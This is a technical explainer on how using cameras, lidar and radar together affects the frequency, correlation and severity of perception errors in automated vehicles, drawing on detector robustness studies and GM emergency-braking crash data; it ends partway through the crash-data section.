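# How Sensor Diversity Affects the Repeatability and Severity of Errors in AI Perception

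## What sensor diversity, repeatable errors and severity mean

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor readings into a description of where the road runs, what else is on it and how those things are moving. The vehicle steers and brakes based on that description, so an error in it can cause a crash. Perception can use one kind of sensor or several. The practical question is whether a car that relies on cameras alone fails more often, more predictably or more harmfully than a car that also carries lidar, which times laser pulses, or radar, which uses radio waves.

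Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi perceives with cameras alone, according to Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026). Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radar units (Waymo, 2024), and the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several kinds of sensor as indispensable.

A sensor modality is a kind of sensing, defined by its physics. Sensor diversity means using two or more modalities for the same task. A car whose only sensors are eight cameras has no sensor diversity, because all eight use the same modality.

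### How each sensor measures, and what defeats it

A camera is a passive sensor that records the light that reaches it. A lens focuses the light through a mosaic of colour filters onto a grid of pixels, and a processor reconstructs the colours to produce a picture. The picture is rich in detail, and the camera is the only one of the three modalities that picks up the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign.

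A camera image doesn't record distance, so software has to estimate it, either by comparing images from cameras set some way apart or by comparing successive images from one moving camera. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the argument over sensors, gives an early example of the problem. In the mid-1990s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns ran two Mercedes sedans on cameras alone, and they needed several video frames to locate a car that had just cut into their lane, which was dangerous at autobahn speed. Distance is still estimated, though cameras and software have improved greatly since then. Tesla says its cars can pick out other vehicles on a highway at up to about 250 metres.

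Lighting also causes problems for cameras. A low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate the pixels, and at night there may be too little light to record a pedestrian in dark clothes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a review of faults in each type of sensor, also lists condensation on the lens, raindrops that block part of the view, and fog, which reduces the contrast of an image.

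Lidar provides its own light by firing laser pulses, and the most common design times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a wall 50 metres away returns after roughly a third of a microsecond. The distance to the wall is half the round trip. Repeating this in many directions produces a "point cloud", a three-dimensional set of measured positions. Waymo (2026) relies on short-range lidar around pedestrians and opening car doors, where centimetres matter.

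Fog, rain and snow scatter lidar pulses, which shortens the sensor's range and thins the point cloud. Very dark or absorptive surfaces reflect little or no light back. Mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the beam, and pulses from another car's lidar can add spurious points. Highly reflective signs can distort the cloud, a problem that Waymo tried to reduce in its latest design.

Radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars. It measures range, and it measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, since the echo from an approaching object comes back at a higher frequency. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov stresses radar's direct measurement of speed and its ability to work through fog, rain and snow. He adds that lidar and radar work just as well in pitch darkness because they are active sensors.

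Radar is weak at measuring angle. Its beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, so an antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam about 4 metres across at 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A simple radar may therefore be unable to tell a car stopped in the lane from one stopped on the shoulder. "Imaging" radars, which Waymo uses, reduce the problem by resolving the scene more finely.

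The other difficulty is that in highly reflective surroundings, a radio wave can bounce more than once on its way back, making the radar report a "ghost target" where there is no object. Possenti and colleagues also cite work showing that water and dust on the radar's cover weaken the signal, so Miller goes a little too far in calling radar "serenely unaffected" by rain, snow and fog.

These weaknesses only partly overlap. The camera fails in darkness, but lidar is unaffected. Future Transport News' *Waymo autonomous vehicles still depend on seeing the world clearly* explains that dense fog degrades the camera and also reduces lidar's performance at long distance, while radar may still track the vehicles ahead. Lidar therefore complements a camera well at night but much less well in fog.

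A second sensor also can back up the first only if it measures the same thing. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) distinguish redundant sensors from complementary ones in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, a study of how much test driving it takes to show that a car's sensors are reliable. A camera that classifies an object and a radar that locates it are complementary. They do different jobs, so neither backs up the other. A car with all three modalities may be able to detect a solid object ahead with any of them, but read a traffic light with only one.

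### Errors that repeat

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. As Possenti and colleagues summarise it, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a cracked lens is a fault, a pedestrian missing from the car's list of objects is an error, and the car then not braking is a failure.

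Perception errors include missed detections, where the system fails to detect an object that is present, and false detections, where it reports an object or hazard that isn't there. Berk and colleagues also count large errors in position or speed, and wrong labels, such as a cyclist recorded as a pedestrian. Any of these errors can repeat, and "repeat" has three different meanings.

**Over successive measurements.** Lidar and radar measure the scene in cycles, which Berk and colleagues assume last 0.05 seconds each. An error confined to one cycle is usually harmless, because systems such as adaptive cruise control and collision protection act only on information that stays consistent over several cycles. For example, a phantom object that appears in only one cycle is gone before the brakes respond. An error that persists over several cycles passes this check because the software can't distinguish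 it from correct information.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a repeated perception error can become harmful. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour (20 metres a second) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If its perception system detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead and the brakes act at once, the car stops with 5 metres to spare. The system runs every 50 milliseconds, so the car travels one metre further before braking for each cycle in which the system misses the obstacle. After one missed cycle, the car still stops in time. After ten, or half a second, it hits the obstacle at about 32 kilometres an hour, and after twenty, at about 56 kilometres an hour.

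Long runs of errors would be absurdly rare if each cycle were a fresh roll of the dice. They are not so rare, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. Berk and colleagues name objects that reflect poorly, strong gusts of rain and a low sun that blinds optical sensors, all of which tend to last a few seconds. Their model builds up a run one step at a time:

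rate of runs of at least *j* errors = rate of runs of at least *j* − 1 errors × chance that the error continues

Suppose an error has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in any cycle. If cycles were independent, the chance of ten errors in a row would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If an error that has started has a 90% chance of continuing each time, the chance of ten in a row is 0.001 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 in 10,000. The chance of an error starting is the same in both cases, so counting how often errors begin gives very little information about the danger.

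A repeatable error happens again whenever its triggering conditions return, in any vehicle running the same software. Human drivers' bad habits are mostly their own, but a carmaker installs the same perception software in thousands of cars. Waymo writes that its vehicles regularly meet "one-in-a-million events" because they drive millions of miles a week. An error trigger that occurs once in a million miles, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime, occurs in such a fleet every week.

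In May 2016 and again in March 2019, Teslas in Autopilot mode (the company's driver-assistance system) drove into the sides of white tractor-trailers crossing highways in Florida. Both crashes were fatal. According to Miller, US investigators found both times that the vision system had failed to detect the broad side of a white truck against a bright sky, despite three years of development between the crashes. Miller cites the crashes as evidence against camera-only driving, but both cars date from when Tesla still fitted radar, which the same article says it removed in 2021 and 2022. The crashes are therefore evidence that an error can recur, but weak evidence about what a second type of sensor would have done.

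An error that repeats across a fleet under known conditions is easier to fix than a random one, because engineers can reproduce it. A single software update can then remove it from every car.

In the third meaning, a repeatable error is one that occurs at the same time in two sensors that are supposed to back each other up. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the failures of two systems coincide on the same inputs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always together. Berk and colleagues point out that whatever prolongs an error in one sensor, such as a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object, can also cause an error in the other. In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one event or defect makes several supposedly redundant parts fail together. Sensors can also fail together because they share a power supply or a gap in their software's training data.

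An error can repeat in one of these ways without repeating in the others. A radar knocked out of alignment in a parking accident will give wrong angles for weeks, but only in that car, and the car's cameras will be unaffected. A camera network that never learned to recognise an overturned truck will miss it in every cycle and in every car of the fleet, while a lidar on the same car measures the truck accurately.

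### How often against how badly

Severity means the harm that follows an error, measured by injuries, deaths or impact speed. It can change independently of error frequency, and even in the opposite direction. Berk and colleagues combine all error types into a single rate, but acknowledge that the types occur with different probabilities and may not matter equally for safety.

Suppose a perception system makes 100 errors over some distance, of which 99 are brief slowdowns for phantom objects and one is a missed pedestrian. After engineers change the software, 90 of the slowdowns disappear, but the system misses two pedestrians over the same distance. The error count has fallen from 100 to 11, even though the number of errors likely to kill someone has doubled.

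Speed can also make the two diverge. Miller observes that human drivers slow down in strong glare and that a camera-only car should do the same, while a car with lidar can maintain its speed. This helps get people to their destinations, but it also means the lidar-equipped car is travelling faster when it does miss something. Designers can use part of the safety margin from better sensing to let the car drive faster. Determining whether the remaining crashes are then milder or worse requires crash data.

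### One network or separate channels

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate. The statistical paper *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists six ways of arranging sensors and neural networks. The main choice is between two of them. Engineers can feed every sensor's data into one network, which learns to weigh them together, or give each sensor its own network and merge the results afterwards.

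The second arrangement can go as far as giving each sensor set a separate channel, with its own perception software and the ability to detect an object alone. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, has designed its robotaxi platform this way. Miller describes two subsystems that run in parallel, one using only cameras and the other only lidar and radar, each meant to be able to drive the car safely by itself.

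A single network is good at combining weak evidence from different sensors. A pedestrian at dusk might produce a few dim pixels and a handful of lidar points. Neither is convincing alone, but a network that receives both can still detect a person. Some form of sensor fusion has been the usual approach since the desert races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised in the 2000s. Miller credits fusion for the success of Stanley, the Stanford car that won in 2005, because radar could still pick up metal obstacles when dust hid the course from the camera and the lasers.

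The drawback of fusion is that all the sensor data passes through one network, which becomes a single point of failure. If that network has learned to disregard some pattern, it can do so in both camera and lidar data, leaving a good lidar measurement unused. Possenti and colleagues also note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty or why. A car that fuses its data therefore still needs software to detect when a sensor's data has become unreliable (degradation detection) and warn the driver or limit the system.

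Separate channels are also easier to test, at least in theory. Berk and colleagues set a target of no more than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. Showing with 95% probability that a single sensor meets this target would take at least 19.2 million hours of test driving without such an error, or about 2,200 years of nonstop driving for one car. With three sensors that fail independently and decide by majority vote, about 40 hours would be enough, because each sensor needs to meet only a far looser target. The model is simplified, since it assumes identical sensors and uses a vote in place of the fusion methods in real cars, but engineers find the idea attractive because it could reduce testing so much.

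Separate channels need a rule for handling disagreements, and that rule determines which kind of error the car will make. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a group of networks that reports a pedestrian if any one network does. Missed detections fall as the group grows, but the researchers expect false detections to rise. The table shows this trade-off for channels that each miss one real object in a thousand and raise one false alarm in a thousand chances, assuming all errors are independent.

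| Rule for reporting an object | Missed detections per million chances | False detections per million chances |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels is enough | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two channels must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two of three channels must agree | 3 | 3 |

With two channels, the either-of-two rule makes missed detections a thousand times rarer but doubles the number of false ones. That is often worthwhile, since failing to brake for a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, but a car that brakes hard for nothing on a highway may be hit from behind. The two-of-three rule requires a third channel but keeps both kinds of error down to about three in a million, which means slightly more missed detections than under the either-of-two rule and far fewer false ones. The figures in every row with more than one channel depend on the assumption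 that the channels' errors are independent.

### When both channels fail together

Take two equally reliable channels, where either one is enough to detect an object. Each misses an object with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ. The car misses the object only if both channels do. For events that either happen or do not, the correlation is by definition the excess of joint failures over what chance would produce, divided by the largest excess possible:

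ρ = (P(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives the probability that both fail:

P(both) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the result is roughly *p*² + ρ*p*. The first term is the probability that both channels err by coincidence, and the second is the probability added by the correlation between their errors.

Suppose each channel misses one object in a thousand, so *p* = 0.001. If ρ = 0, the second term is zero and both channels miss the same object one time in a million. If ρ = 0.25, the first term is still one in a million, but the second is about 250 in a million. Both channels then miss the same object about once in 4,000 times, which is only about four times less often than one channel alone misses an object.

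Berk and colleagues show that when errors are rare, the correlation ρ is approximately the chance that the second sensor errs given that the first has. At a ρ of 0.25, the second sensor misses about a quarter of what the first misses and catches the rest. Making both sensors more accurate does not change that fraction if ρ stays the same. If each sensor's error probability *p* falls to one in 10,000, the pair fails about once in 40,000 times, which is still a quarter as often as one sensor alone.

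Gottschalk and colleagues stress that a second channel gives its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as *p* or smaller. At ρ = 0.001 the pair in the example fails twice in a million, and at ρ = 0.01 it fails about 11 times in a million. They remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and those they measured between small image classifiers were far higher. In Berk and colleagues' three-sensor system, a correlation of one in 100,000 makes the error rate about seven million times higher than it would be if the sensors' errors were independent. But even with that correlation, the three sensors together err roughly 30,000 times less often than one of them alone.

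Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing ρ is low for two channels takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy was supposed to avoid the need for that much data. An engineer who doesn't collect it is assuming independence, and the 40-hour test depends on that assumption.

Errors in two sensors can be correlated because the same conditions degrade both, and diversity might reduce that correlation if the sensors rely on physics that fails in different conditions. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time in heavy fog. Its camera channel misses 9% of objects in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather, which averages out to about one in a thousand. Suppose its lidar channel has the same error rates, and the two channels err independently within each kind of weather. Although fog is the only link between them, both channels miss the same object about 81 times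 in a million, because about 90% of each channel's errors fall in the same 1% of the driving. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08.

Replacing the lidar with a radar that misses one object in a thousand in any weather would bring the joint miss rate back down to one in a million. The radar's average is no better than the lidar's, but the joint rate falls because the radar's errors don't cluster in fog. A real radar would probably miss more than one in a thousand, since its coarse angular resolution makes a pedestrian beside a parked car hard to pick out. But even a radar that missed one object in fifty, twenty times as many as the lidar, would leave about 20 joint misses in a million, a quarter as many as with the lidar.

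## Object detectors tested with damaged camera and lidar input

The miss rates in that fog example are invented. Researchers get more realistic ones by damaging recorded driving data in a controlled way and running an object detector (software that finds and locates objects) on the result. The main 2026 studies all use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The recording car carried six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars, and the data include labelled three-dimensional boxes around the objects. The studies leave out the radar data and test only combinations of cameras and lidar.

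### How the tests work

In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) damage the data in eight ways. For the cameras, they add haze and water droplets, darken the picture, cover part of it, or blank out whole cameras. For the lidar, they remove beams, delete distant points, cut a wedge out of the view, or rotate and shift the point cloud so that it no longer lines up with the images. Each kind of damage has three levels; the lowest level of camera loss, for instance, blanks one camera and the highest blanks all six. Every detector receives the same damaged samples, and the gap between its clean and damaged scores shows how much it depended on the missing information.

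The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence value. On nuScenes a box is correct if its centre, viewed from above, lies within a set distance of the centre of a real object of the same class. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct one, calculates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. It then sums these values and divides by the number of real objects, so an object the detector misses contributes zero.

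Suppose a scene contains four cars, and the detector reports five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses one car, which counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Suppose also that the second box is 0.8 metres from its car. If the permitted distance is 0.5 metres, that box counts as a false detection, and the average precision falls to (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375. nuScenes averages over four permitted distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), which gives 0.61 for the cars in this example, and then averages the results for ten classes of object. The official formula smooths the values slightly, and papers often print 0.61 as 61.

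### One overhead map from two sensors

Several of the studies build on BEVFusion, a detector from 2022 whose name refers to the bird's-eye view. It combines its sensors in five steps:

1. An image network converts each camera picture into features, which are numbers that summarise the shapes and textures at each place in the picture.
2. The network estimates how far away each of those places is. It uses the estimates to position the features in three-dimensional space and then projects them down onto an overhead map of the car's surroundings.
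3. A lidar network groups the laser points into small cells, extracts features from them and flattens the result onto a map of the same size, with no need for distance estimates.
4. The software stacks the two maps, so that each square holds the camera features for that spot followed by the lidar features.
5. A further network processes the stacked map, correcting small misalignments caused by wrong distance estimates, and a final stage outputs the boxes.

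Engineers normally train the fifth step with both sensors working. The lidar features locate things precisely, while the camera features are placed only as accurately as the distance estimates allow, so training tends to produce a network that locates objects by lidar and uses the images to refine the result. If the lidar fails, most of the numbers in each square disappear (256 out of 336 in a standard configuration). The camera features are intact, but the last network was never trained to find objects with them alone.

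In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) report that BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 without its cameras, and 1.1 without its lidar. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists three other fused detectors that drop to about zero without lidar. The table gives the scores for complete data and for the total loss of either modality.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost | Figures from |
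|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 | Essl and colleagues |
| SB-BEVFusion (repaired) | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | Essl and colleagues |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | Thai and colleagues |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | Thai and colleagues |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | Thai and colleagues |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | Thai and colleagues |
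| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 | Thai and colleagues |
| MoME (repaired) | 70.7 | 42.1 | 63.2 | Thai and colleagues |

Detectors designed for cameras alone score about 34 to 37 on the same clean data, according to *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026), so the images do not explain the zeros. A car with a BEVFusion-type detector and a failed lidar would therefore detect objects far worse than a car built without lidar. The failure is also repeatable, because every vehicle running that network would lose its detections whenever its lidar stopped.

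Partial losses follow the same pattern. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, narrowed the lidar's field of view and left all six cameras working. BEVFusion scored 68.5 with the full 360-degree view, 31.0 with half of it and 16.4 with a quarter. The reduced scores are below half and a quarter of 68.5, so the detector did no better than if it had found nothing outside the lidar's view, even though the cameras covered that whole area. Removing one of the six cameras lowered the score by only about four points.

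The table also shows that the collapse is avoidable. CMT's developers hid one sensor's data during part of the training. MoME has separate decoders for camera features, lidar features and the two together, and sends each candidate object to one of them. Both still detect many objects without lidar, and with complete data they are at least as accurate as the detectors that fail.

### What the repairs recover

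Essl and colleagues made three changes to BEVFusion. First, they gave the camera and lidar maps the same number of features per square. Second, they averaged the two maps instead of stacking them, as the original does. If one sensor is missing, their version passes on the other map unchanged. The last network therefore always receives an input of the same shape. Third, they trained that network on a shuffled mixture in which each sample appears three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone.

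These changes raised the score from 1.1 to 20.0 without lidar and from 56.4 to 64.5 without cameras, and didn't reduce accuracy on complete data. But 20.0 is still well below UniBEV's 35.0 and below the scores of the dedicated camera detectors. This is probably in part because the researchers left BEVFusion's image network unchanged, and it had learned to supplement lidar rather than replace it.

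The rule for missing sensors also works only if the software registers that a sensor is missing. A camera with mud on its lens keeps delivering images, so the detector keeps averaging bad features with good ones. Essl and colleagues also tested damaged input, using lost lidar beams, fog on the images, motion blur and two kinds of misalignment. They used the composite nuScenes score, which also counts errors in size, heading and speed. Averaged over all these corruptions at three levels, the original scored 52.7 and the repaired version 53.2, so the repair barely helped.

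Corrupted sensor data can lower a detector's score more than missing data. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the detector MoME scored 72.1 on clean data, 63.8 with all six cameras blank, and 44.6 with all six delivering very dark, noisy images. BEVFusion and CMT also scored higher with no images than with dark ones, but DeepInteraction scored lower. Thai and colleagues found a more extreme case with lidar. When they added the stray points that another car's lidar can cause, MoME's score fell to 10.8, about a quarter of its score with no lidar. MoME's developers had trained it to cope with sensor failures, but evidently not with stray points of this kind.

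Detecting sensor degradation could improve accuracy as well as warn the driver, because switching off a bad sensor may be better than using it. This applies only if the object detector still works with the remaining sensors, and BEVFusion does not work without its lidar.

Two of the studies try to correct the damaged features instead. Dong and colleagues leave BEVFusion unchanged and insert a small network between the combined map and the final stage. The network rescales the features, marks areas where the data look unreliable and adds corrections there. About half of its training samples contained simulated damage. In severe darkness, it raised BEVFusion's score from 58.8 to 63.2, recovering almost half of the lost accuracy. After the worst loss of lidar beams, it raised the score from 12.1 to 17.5, recovering about a tenth of the loss, probably because most of the information about position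 was gone.

Thai and colleagues apply their corrections earlier, to each sensor's features before the detector combines them. They state that this helps when a sensor is damaged but still delivering data. With the corrections, MoME's score on the test with the stray lidar points rose from 10.8 to 16.3. Its score with no lidar fell from 42.4 to 42.1, and its accuracy on clean data fell by half a point.

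### Single sensors and fused detectors in bad weather

Total sensor loss is rare compared with rain and fog. Zhao and colleagues compare detectors of all three kinds under simulated weather, and the scores below are all from their study.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Cameras | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
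| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

BEVFusion scores higher than every single-sensor detector in every column. In snow the camera detectors nearly stop working, while BEVFusion loses less than six points. In fog DETR3D and BEVFusion each lose about a fifth of their scores, and CenterPoint loses about a quarter. BEVFusion stays ahead in fog because it started with a higher score; its relative loss is no smaller than DETR3D's.

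It is harder to say how much of BEVFusion's lead comes from sensor diversity. A stronger lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, scores 65.1 on clean data, so adding cameras to good lidar software may raise the clean score by only three or four points. Adding lidar to cameras appears to raise it by about 30. But the camera detectors in the table date from 2021, and the scoring favours lidar, which measures distance, because a predicted box must be within a few metres of the object. PointPillars, a lidar detector, scores below the camera detector DETR3D on clean data, so the software matters as well as the sensor.

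SARFusion is Zhao and colleagues' own design, and like MoME it has one branch for cameras, one for lidar and one for both together. It adds a summary of the scene's conditions, such as whether it is foggy or dark. The researchers train the network to produce this summary by matching it to short text descriptions of the conditions. For each candidate object, a router combines the summary with the camera and lidar features near that spot and chooses a branch. In the same fog, a nearby car could go to the lidar branch and a distant pedestrian with only a few lidar points to the camera branch. When the researchers disabled the lidar, the router sent most objects to the camera branch, but they give no accuracy score for that case.

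The three-branch design needs the router to match a single fused branch on clean data. It scored 52.4 without the router, compared with 70.7 for the single branch. Adding the router raised the score to 70.8, and adding the scene summary raised it to 71.1.

In fog, SARFusion scores 69.2, which is 15 points more than BEVFusion. Zhao and colleagues claim a gain of 7.8 points over CMT, the best earlier detector they tested, for which they give a fog score of 61.4. Dong and colleagues give CMT a fog score of 66.3, which would reduce the gain to 2.9 points. They also give 67.9 for MoME, which the SARFusion comparison omits, and the gain over MoME would be 1.3 points. SARFusion's router was also trained on artificially degraded data, which BEVFusion's standard training does not include, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the routing.

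Dong and colleagues' small correction network raises BEVFusion's score to 67.9 in fog too, nearly its clean score. Two quite different repairs therefore recover most of the accuracy that BEVFusion loses in simulated fog, using the same sensor data. For this detector, at least, the loss came more from the original network's inability to use data in an unfamiliar form than from information missing from the sensor data.

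### Faults that reach every sensor

The repairs mostly assume that one sensor's data is good when the other's is bad. Possenti and colleagues' November 2026 taxonomy sorts sensor faults by cause, which helps to identify when that assumption holds. Its five categories are hardware, environment, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact.

Hardware faults usually affect one sensor. Dead pixels affect a camera, an ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range, and a failing amplifier weakens a radar. Some environmental faults, such as glare, also usually affect one sensor. A second modality is most useful against these single-sensor faults. Dirt, condensation and rain, however, can degrade all three.

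Ding and colleagues applied heavy fog, snow and motion blur to the lidar data alone, to the camera images alone, and to both together. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how many points BEVFusion lost from its score of 68.5 on undamaged data.

| Damage | Lidar only | Cameras only | Sum of the two | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
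| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In all three cases, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. When fog affects only the cameras or only the lidar, clean data from the other sensor make up for part of the damage. When fog affects both, neither can fully compensate for the other. Tests that damage one sensor at a time therefore underestimate the effect of real weather, which rarely affects only one.

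Ding and colleagues blame part of the loss on detectors mixing camera and lidar features early, which lets bad data from one sensor corrupt the other's features. Their design first separates the features that both sensors share, such as an object's size and position, from those that only one can supply, then recombines them with weights based on how reliable each appears. It scored 63.9 when fog affected both sensors, five points more than BEVFusion, but the gain was only two points when snow or motion blur affected both.

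Calibration faults can occur even when every sensor works perfectly. To combine a camera with a lidar, the software must know each one's exact position and angle on the car, and vibration, heat or a repair can shift one of them slightly. At 50 metres, a two-degree error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by about 1.7 metres, nearly the width of a car. When Dong and colleagues introduced a two-degree error with a 20-centimetre shift, BEVFusion's score fell from 69.2 to 46.8, a far bigger loss than from blanking all six cameras. Their fix recovered less than a point. Possenti and colleagues add that giving a suspect sensor less weight can't correct a wrong position, and that a gradual shift is especially hard to notice because the system keeps running.

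Timing faults, which the taxonomy puts under software, have a similar effect. If a camera image arrives a tenth of a second late in a car travelling at 20 metres a second, a parked car's position differs by two metres between the image and the lidar data. At eight-tenths of a second, the longest camera delay in Possenti and colleagues' fault simulator, the difference is 16 metres. Detectors on nuScenes also merge ten successive lidar sweeps into a denser point cloud, correcting each sweep for the car's own movement. In figures that Thai and colleagues reproduce, errors in that correction reduced BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 27.6, one of the two worst results among 21 kinds of damage.

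Sensor diversity adds a possible failure, because a camera and a lidar can become misaligned with each other. A camera-only car avoids this failure, but if it has several cameras, they must still be kept aligned. Separate camera and lidar channels would probably be less affected by misalignment than a fused detector, but they would disagree about an object's position.

Synergistic faults combine causes from the other groups. For example, a small crack in a lens can let in moisture that condenses and scatters light, and in fog, a worn lidar scanner can produce blind spots that come and go. The symptoms can resemble ordinary clutter, so software that checks for one fault at a time may miss them. Possenti and colleagues compiled their list of these faults by combining known single faults, not from records of breakdowns, and it is unknown how common the combinations are on the road.

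Some physical objects can also mislead camera and lidar at the same time, even when both are working normally. All of these common causes raise the correlation ρ in the joint-failure formula, and adding another type of sensor does not remove them.

### From simulated damage to crashes

Nearly all the damage in these studies is simulated, and researchers simulate it in different ways. In Dong and colleagues' most severe test of lidar beam loss, BEVFusion's score fell to 12.1. Their paper gives the number of remaining beams as four in one place and eight in another. When Ding and colleagues reduced the lidar to four and eight beams, the same detector scored 47.3 and 55.8, respectively. Corruption levels therefore aren't comparable across studies, so a repair is best compared with the baseline in its own paper.

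The simulated damage can also be too mild. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores exactly the same in simulated strong sun as on clean data. A low sun that saturates a real camera would almost certainly affect it, as real crashes in glare suggest. Possenti and colleagues warn that they have not calibrated the damage levels in their own simulator against measurements of degraded hardware, and that its results measure a system's sensitivity rather than its safety.

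Dong and colleagues also ran a small test on real roads, using 200 frames from a laboratory car with one front camera and a 32-beam lidar. BEVFusion scored 32.9 by day and 24.1 at night. Their correction network, without further training, raised these scores to 35.3 and 29.2. The larger gain at night agrees with the simulations. BEVFusion's lower score at night is notable because lidar works equally well in the dark, but the day and night scenes may have differed in other ways. The scores are low partly because the car had one camera instead of the six the detector expected.

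Even with a perfect simulation, mAP would not measure how much harm a detector's errors could cause. Within each class, it counts a parked car far off to the side the same as one directly ahead. It also combines missed detections, false detections and badly placed boxes into one number. A lower score in fog therefore doesn't show whether the detector missed distant parked cars or a pedestrian in the car's lane. mAP also doesn't measure how many frames in a row an error lasts, or whether the car slows down in poor visibility.

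Researchers can't calculate ρ from the averages either. Two detectors that each score 60 can miss the same objects or entirely different ones. To measure ρ, researchers would have to run a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes and record which objects both miss.

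## Production cars compared by sensor set

Unlike detector scores, crash records can show whether cars with one set of sensors crash less often than cars with another, and whether their crashes injure fewer people. Fair comparisons are rare because cars with different sensors usually also differ in brand, price and generation of software. General Motors (GM) made one possible by selling two versions of automatic emergency braking, which detects a vehicle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. One version relies on a camera, and the other uses radar, alone or fused with a camera.

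*Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared the two versions on the road. GM supplied equipment records for 10.9 million vehicles, and University of Michigan researchers found 635,712 matches in police crash reports from 14 states. GM paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, but it sold both versions, so it had no obvious interest in which did better.

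### Estimating crash rates without mileage

A robotaxi company can log every mile its cars drive, but police reports on private cars don't record mileage. Cars with radar could therefore appear in fewer crashes just because their owners drive less. The researchers addressed this with quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses a second type of crash as a stand-in for distance driven.

Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the vehicle ahead. It should make little difference to how often other drivers hit the car from behind, which depends mainly on how much time the car spends in traffic. The ratio of the first count to the second therefore works as a crash rate. The table gives the study's counts, with the ratios and unadjusted reductions calculated from them.

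| System | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio | Reduction before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,949 | 57,713 | 0.658 | – |
| Camera, warning only | 9,408 | 18,635 | 0.505 | 23% |
| Camera braking | 4,981 | 14,122 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Radar or fusion braking | 2,074 | 6,205 | 0.334 | 49% |

The odds ratio for camera braking is 0.353 divided by 0.658, or 0.54. Cars with camera braking ran into the vehicle ahead 46% less often than cars without any system, relative to how often other drivers hit each group.

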